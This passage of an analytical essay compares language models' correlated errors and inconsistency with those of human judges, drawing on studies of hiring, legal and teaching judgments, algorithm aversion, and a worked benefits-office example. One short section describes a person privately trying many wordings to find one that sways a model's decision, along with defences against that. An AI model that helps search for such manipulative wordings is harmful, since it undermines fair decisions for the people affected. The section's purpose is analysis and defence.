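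Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring ρ. They had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs fitted a position, and treated the difference between a model's rating and a human rating as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. Averaging ten such models would leave more than two thirds of the error variance. The true correlation is probably lower, because any mistake in the human rating counts as an error for every model.

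The researchers then simulated 20 firms, each interviewing its top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. Some of the agreement between models may be justified, since a weak applicant should rank low at every firm.

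Correlated errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because errors they shared with it counted as correct.

Other question sets show similar clustering. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what chance would produce, to 100%.

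*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

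A majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, which scored about 75% on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, but that is true only for someone who already knows which model is best. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors removed more than half of the possible gain. Some of the hardest questions were unfair, because several depended on documents the models did not receive and one had an inconsistent answer option.

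On two thirds of the questions, some models were right and others were wrong. Models therefore share many errors but are not interchangeable. None of these tests included a matched group of people, who may also be drawn to the same wrong options. Kim and colleagues do cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

### Sixteen models and the same lessons

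*Knowledge without Wisdom* (March 2026) compares shared judgments among models with those of experts. The researchers gave 16 models transcripts of mathematics lessons from American primary schools. They used several styles of prompt to ask for ratings of seven aspects of teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with students' errors. Trained observers had already rated the same lessons from video. The data also included estimates of each teacher's effect on students' test results over the year, adjusted for earlier results and other factors.

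The models' ratings were more closely related to one another than to the experts' ratings. A model's ratings of different aspects of a lesson also tended to rise and fall together more than the experts' did, which suggests that the model's ratings mostly reflected a general impression of good teaching. The internet contains almost no classroom conversations, so the models probably had little relevant training text. They probably also agreed because they all read a transcript, while the experts watched the lesson.

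Matching the experts did not make a model better at identifying the teachers whose students learned most. In many cases, the judgments of models closer to the experts were more negatively related to student learning. Versions of the models that reason at length did no better.

Combining models often made this worse. The researchers tried giving more weight to models that scored well on tests of teaching knowledge and, separately, counting only the lessons on which three models agreed. Combining judgments removes random variation, which strengthens whatever the models have in common. If their shared impression of good teaching is unrelated or opposed to what helps students learn, the combined judgment will reflect that mistake more strongly.

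The study also used generalizability theory to divide the variation in error, measured against the learning estimates, by source. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of it, including 7% for the model alone and 2% for the prompt alone. Switching to another model or rewriting the prompt was therefore unlikely to improve results consistently.

Of the other 85%, only about 14 percentage points came from differences between aspects of teaching and between lessons that were common to all models and prompts. A larger share came from models responding differently to particular lessons, which is pattern noise. Combinations of model, lesson and aspect of teaching contributed 19 points, and combinations of model, lesson and prompt another 14. The estimates are uncertain, and the interval for the prompt's share runs from 0 to 58%.

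The better evidence for shared error is that models often erred in the same direction on the same aspect of the same lesson, even when the size of the error differed. The percentages describe only variation, so they would not show an error of the same size in every rating.

Estimates of a teacher's effect on learning are noisy, and one lesson is a small sample of a year's teaching. The observers had trained on the same scoring guides, so they may have shared errors too. The study is good evidence that agreement among models is a poor sign of accuracy on an unfamiliar task, but it doesn't show that experts avoid the same problem.

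### Whether people can tell where a model will fail

Someone who solves a hard equation can usually do simple arithmetic, so we infer a person's other abilities from a few examples. People make similar inferences about models. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations about a model's performance on one question after seeing it succeed or fail on another. These expectations followed consistent patterns but did not always match the models' abilities. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

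In the Colombian law test, models' written answers were most reliable on questions of medium complexity and, unexpectedly, less reliable on simple ones, such as naming the competent authority. The scoring may partly explain this, because a simple question often has one precise answer that is either right or wrong.

Still, human judgments of difficulty often help predict where models will fail. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments. Their accuracy fell as human ratings of difficulty rose, but their own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. They identified the hardest tasks, but their ratings of the other tasks barely tracked their success.

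How hard people found Dutch word puzzles also predicted model accuracy in *The Shared Word* (2026). Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 47% of the puzzles for which all three human judgments were right and 18% of those for which all three were wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles in the second group, so human difficulty is less useful for predicting whether a model this strong will fail.

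*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that language models' errors in understanding sentences resembled people's mainly when the models were neither very weak nor very strong. Weak models failed on both the difficult sentences and the simpler ones used for comparison, while strong models succeeded on both. Garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to a wrong interpretation partway through, were an exception, because they were hard even for stronger models.

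People and models may fail on different problems even when their mistakes look alike. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In one, the rule was to colour the least common shape red. Many people coloured the rightmost shape instead, which fitted the first two examples but not the third. Choosing the wrong feature was the most common error for both people and models. The errors of the two most accurate model settings were hard to distinguish from people's.

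However, a puzzle's difficulty for people was only weakly related to its difficulty for the models. Across 400 puzzles, people's success rates had rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.34 with those of the four model settings, while the settings had correlations of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. Three of the settings used the same model with different amounts of reasoning, which probably explains the highest correlations, but even the lowest correlation between settings was well above any correlation with people.

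Studdiford and Lupyan found a closer match between people and models in everyday reasoning. Models were more likely to answer a scenario correctly when people did too, and this held fairly consistently across models. Human experience is therefore a reasonable first guide to where a model will fail in everyday reasoning, but a much weaker one for abstract puzzles.

Running a model several times on the same case can also warn of possible errors. The fingerprint study showed that human inconsistency clusters in borderline cases, and models' inconsistency has a similar pattern. In the study by Hägele and colleagues, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was uncertain. When a model's answers vary, a user can send the case to a person. This check will miss errors that the model repeats every time, including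 most of those it shares with other models.

### Choosing words to get a particular answer

Someone trying to influence a model's decision may be able to test many wordings in private and then use the one that works, whereas a court judge would notice somebody making the same request ten times. If ten wordings each had an independent 10% chance of changing the decision, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time. The real chance would probably be lower because the wordings would have related effects.

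A wording that sways one model may work wherever organisations use that model, and it is more likely to work on other models because their errors are correlated. People's reactions vary more, so a phrase that sways one judge may fail with another.

Wording can sway people too. Advertisers and lawyers choose words for their effect, and the lung cancer experiment showed that even experienced physicians are susceptible. An organisation can also defend a model against this in ways that would be impractical with people. It can test thousands of wordings in advance, put each case to the model in several forms, and have a person review any case where the answers differ.

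Most experiments on rewording measure how often an ordinary change in wording alters an answer. That rate can be low even if a few wordings alter many answers, and someone searching for those wordings needs to find only one.

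## Whether criticism of machine brittleness applies a double standard

People who defend models against the charge of brittleness often reply that humans are inconsistent too. As an argument, this has three premises:

1. People change their answers to the same case, and to reworded versions of it, much as models do.
2. We still credit people with understanding and trust them with decisions.
3. A fault that does not disqualify people should not disqualify models.

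If all three are true, inconsistency alone is no reason to deny that models understand a subject or to keep them from making decisions.

The studies described so far support the first premise better for repeated judgments than for rewording. Even if that premise were exactly true, the argument would only remove one objection to models, without showing that they understand anything or decide well. Someone could also apply the same standard to people and models by trusting people less. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein want organisations to reduce human noise rather than excuse it. In his Econlib review, Kling says this amounts to asking people to behave more like machines, and concludes that computers will take over more human work.

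Whether a model understands its task is a separate question from whether it should make decisions. A formula that predicts loan defaults can be worth using even though it understands nothing, and a doctor who understands medicine may be unfit to diagnose patients after a night without sleep. We need to know why an answer changed to judge whether a model understands, but whether it should make decisions depends on how many errors it makes, who suffers from them and whether anyone corrects them.

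### Whether inconsistency shows a lack of understanding

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021) that critics of AI compare it with an idealised human. He calls this mistake anthropofabulation and also finds it in research on animals. For example, some researchers tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap, but tested chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers.

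Buckner also answers the criticism that image-recognition software is brittle. Changes to a picture that people cannot see may cause the software to misclassify it, which critics take as evidence that it never learned to recognise objects. Buckner cites two findings in reply. In the first, people looked at meaningless images that software had labelled as objects. When they had to choose from a list of labels, they could guess the software's label with high accuracy. The software may therefore have detected a real resemblance but, unlike a person, had no option to label the image as showing nothing. In the second, software trained only on altered images could still classify ordinary ones. Removing the features that made software vulnerable to alterations also made it worse at classifying ordinary images, so those features seem to be useful clues that people miss.

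Buckner deliberately leaves language out of his argument, and his point about altered images is hard to extend to paraphrases, because an altered image may contain a real clue to a different label, while a paraphrase with the same meaning gives no reason to change an answer. His more general demand, that researchers examine human performance as sceptically as machine performance, applies just as well to language. He also accepts that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people.

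*Anthropocentric bias* (2024) makes a similar complaint about how researchers judge language models. When a model fails a test, they infer that it lacks the ability, but when it passes, they do not infer that it has the ability. The paper suggests that this may come from a reasonable wish to avoid reading human abilities into software, but objects to correcting one bias with another.

There can be a good reason to treat success and failure differently. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that tests of human abilities often make assumptions that do not hold for AI, which may pass by memorising answers or exploiting shortcuts. Rewording a problem can expose this if it removes the shortcut without making the reasoning harder. In the letter puzzles described earlier, replacing the Latin alphabet with symbols greatly reduced GPT-4o's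 performance but hardly affected adults'. This is evidence that the model's ability was less general than the adults', even though people are inconsistent in other ways.

The same reasoning applies to people. Students who could check a rule about underage drinking but not one about lettered cards probably had no general method for checking rules. Their failure does not show that they could not reason at all, and critics of models should draw equally limited conclusions.

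Run-to-run variation is much weaker evidence about understanding, because lowering the model's temperature can remove most of it. In Firestone's terms, the variation mainly affects performance rather than competence.

### The case for holding models to the same standard

The best-known version of the argument about decisions concerns transparency. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) responds to the worry that nobody can explain how some AI systems reach their decisions by arguing that people can't fully explain their own decisions either. A loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's clothes within seconds and think of respectable reasons afterwards.

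Zerilli and his co-authors criticise a 2018 report in which a House of Lords committee held that no AI system should have a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. In law, medicine and finance, the committee was willing to require more transparent systems even if they were less accurate. Zerilli and his co-authors object that this would keep the most capable systems out of fields where people already make decisions without meeting the same standard. They support a right to an explanation, but think the explanation should consist of the kind of reasons people normally give one another.

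Their argument also applies easily to consistency. Suppose a model would change 5% of its diagnoses if asked again in different words, and a hospital's doctors would change 10% of theirs. If the two are otherwise equally good, rejecting the model because of its 5% would leave patients with the less consistent option.

People may not notice that they are applying a double standard. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think we demand explanations from algorithms because we wrongly believe we understand how people decide (described in Young, 2022). Organisations also overestimate how consistent people are, as the audit of insurance underwriters showed.

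Experiments also suggest that people forgive human errors more easily than algorithmic ones. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants used data such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real MBA students had done. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 predictions by a statistical model along with the true results. Others made 15 predictions themselves and learned the results, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

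The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, but participants who had seen its predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. This also happened when the alternative was another person's predictions, so overconfidence in their own ability can't be the whole explanation.

In these experiments, people lost money by avoiding the model. But they were reacting to its errors, not its inconsistency, and the model was a statistical formula, not a language model. The studies show that people can judge machines unfairly, but not that any particular criticism of language models is unfair. An engineer with an irrational dislike of algorithms could still be right that a model is too unreliable to use.

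Later research suggests that the aversion is limited. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it even slightly. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a person and the task did not require personal treatment, such as predicting a product's sales. They avoided it when they thought it was less capable.

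Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results on how consumers respond to AI and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that some of this aversion comes from how researchers study it. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be less favourable than one to the alternative about 56% of the time, compared with 50% with no aversion. An effect this small is unlikely to be the main reason for criticism of brittle models.

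### The case for different standards

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects one of the premises of Zerilli and his co-authors. Hill argues that even if AI is as transparent as people, it may need to be more transparent because its hidden processes are more dangerous. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are similar in everyone, whereas those of AI systems change quickly and depend on the data and goals that developers give them. Hill expects people to go on being racist "in predictable ways", but fears that AI will create new forms of racism and new ways to hide them.

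On this view, the same standard applies to people and AI, which is how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are. Hill adds that if new kinds of people appeared who changed as quickly as AI and might be as indifferent to human concerns, we should not trust them with decisions either.

The same reply applies to consistency, since two judges who change their answers equally often may not be equally dangerous. But Hill supports the factual claims with examples, not measurements. People are also less uniform than the argument suggests, as the wide differences between asylum judges showed. The claim that models' errors can be more extreme has better evidence, since only models made two-class errors in the cardiovascular risk test.

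Accountability is another reason for a stricter standard. A manager can question, retrain or dismiss an officer who keeps making indefensible decisions, but dismissal can't penalise a model. The organisation using the model can still be responsible for it. In a passage that Hill quotes, Zerilli and colleagues compare compulsory software updates to professionals' mandatory continuing education. Such updates only work if someone has a duty to look for errors and the power to correct them. Suppliers can make errors harder to find and correct by treating their data and methods as trade secrets.

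The second premise of the double-standard argument is also incomplete, because we rarely trust individuals without checks. Zerilli and his co-authors note that public bodies often use committees, juries and appeal courts to reduce the noise of individual decision makers. Patients can also ask for a second opinion. These checks work because a second person does not repeat all of the first person's errors. Since models share many errors, a second model is a weaker check, and asking the same model again may be no check. A model could therefore be as consistent as a single doctor and still be a poor replacement for a clinic where doctors check each other's work.

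### One model in place of forty officers

Suppose 10,000 people who are entitled to disability payments apply to a benefits office each year. The office has 40 officers, and each claim goes to whichever officer is free. Some officers are stricter than others, and most vary from day to day. Together they wrongly refuse 1,000 of these applicants, or 10%, and no group of applicants fares worse than any other.

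The office is considering a model that always gives the same answer to the same claim, however the applicant words it. The model would wrongly refuse only 600 people, but these would be all the applicants whose illness comes and goes, because the model treats one good week as proof that someone can work. Any objection to this model has to be about something other than inconsistency.

Without appeals, the model makes 40% fewer errors, but if people can appeal, the result depends on who hears the appeal. The table shows how many people would still be wrongly refused if a second officer repeated a fifth of the first officer's wrong refusals and the model repeated all of its own. A fifth is about the rate for a second examiner in the fingerprint study.

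| First decision and appeal | Nobody appeals | Half appeal | Everyone appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer, then another officer | 1,000 | 600 | 200 |
| Model, then the same model | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Model, then an officer | 600 | 360 | 120 |

If the model also decides appeals, it does better than the officers only when fewer than half of the people it refuses file an appeal. Using the model for first decisions and officers for appeals leaves the fewest errors, but only if the officers judge appeals independently of the model. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* warns of automation bias, the tendency to treat automated decisions as inherently fair or better. If officers upheld more than a third of the model's wrong refusals, more than 200 errors would remain even if everyone appealed, and using officers for both stages would be better.

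The size of the bias matters too. If 1,200 applicants had an illness that comes and goes, the model would make more errors than the officers even without appeals. A model can easily acquire a bias from past decisions, because it learns to predict what officers decided, not who was entitled to the money. If the office trained it only on the files of its strictest officers, their severity would affect every applicant instead of a few, and what used to be level noise would become bias. *Shutting Out Noise* makes this point about a model trained on the sentences of the harshest court judges.

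The officers and the model distribute their errors differently. Every entitled applicant has a 10% risk of being wrongly refused by the officers, whereas the model is certain to refuse 600 of them and poses no risk to the other 9,400. Those 600 would get the same answer if they applied again, or if they moved to an area where the office used the same model. Someone who believes every applicant should have a fair chance could reasonably prefer the officers, despite the 400 extra errors.

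However, consistent errors are easier to find and correct. The model's 600 wrong refusals would form a pattern because they involve people with similar illnesses, while the officers' 1,000 would look like unrelated bad luck. *Shutting Out Noise* suggests that such a pattern may also be easier to challenge in court. It contrasts this with *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, a 2011 case in which employees could not bring a joint discrimination claim, partly because they failed to show that managers' separate decisions went in a common direction. Correcting the model once could help all 600 people, while improving human decisions might mean retraining 40 officers. The model is therefore a much better choice if the office checks refusals by type of illness than if nobody would notice the bias for years.

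### Where the two sides disagree

Some of the disagreement is about whether to compare a model with an average person or with the best. In the cardiovascular test, some models did as well as the clinicians taken together, but the best clinician did far better. A hospital should compare the model with whoever would otherwise see the patient, so the best clinician is the right comparison only if the hospital could send every case to someone that good. It can measure how consistent its own staff are with a noise audit.

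The two sides may also have different uses in mind. An unreliable model could be dangerous as a replacement for a radiologist but still useful as an addition, if the radiologist reads every scan anyway and the model sometimes detects a cancer that the radiologist missed. Tests of the model alone can't show how useful it would be as an addition, because staff may ignore its good advice or follow its mistakes. A trial would have to compare staff decisions with and without the model. It should also record what happens when staff can change the model's answers. The 2016 research on algorithm aversion suggests that people are more willing to use a model if they can change its answers, but each change may bring back some of the noise that the model had removed.

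Finally, comparing single decisions may lead to a different verdict from comparing whole systems. In the benefits office, the model makes fewer errors than the officers on first decisions (6% against 10%), but its system leaves more errors standing if most people appeal and the model also hears the appeals. Most experiments on rewording and repetition measure only single decisions. To estimate how many errors remain after appeals, the office would also need to know how many people appeal, how often the reviewer repeats the original mistake and how long a bias goes unnoticed. Before replacing anyone, it could measure how often mistakes would be repeated by having officers and the model judge the same claims independently and checking how often they make the same mistakes.
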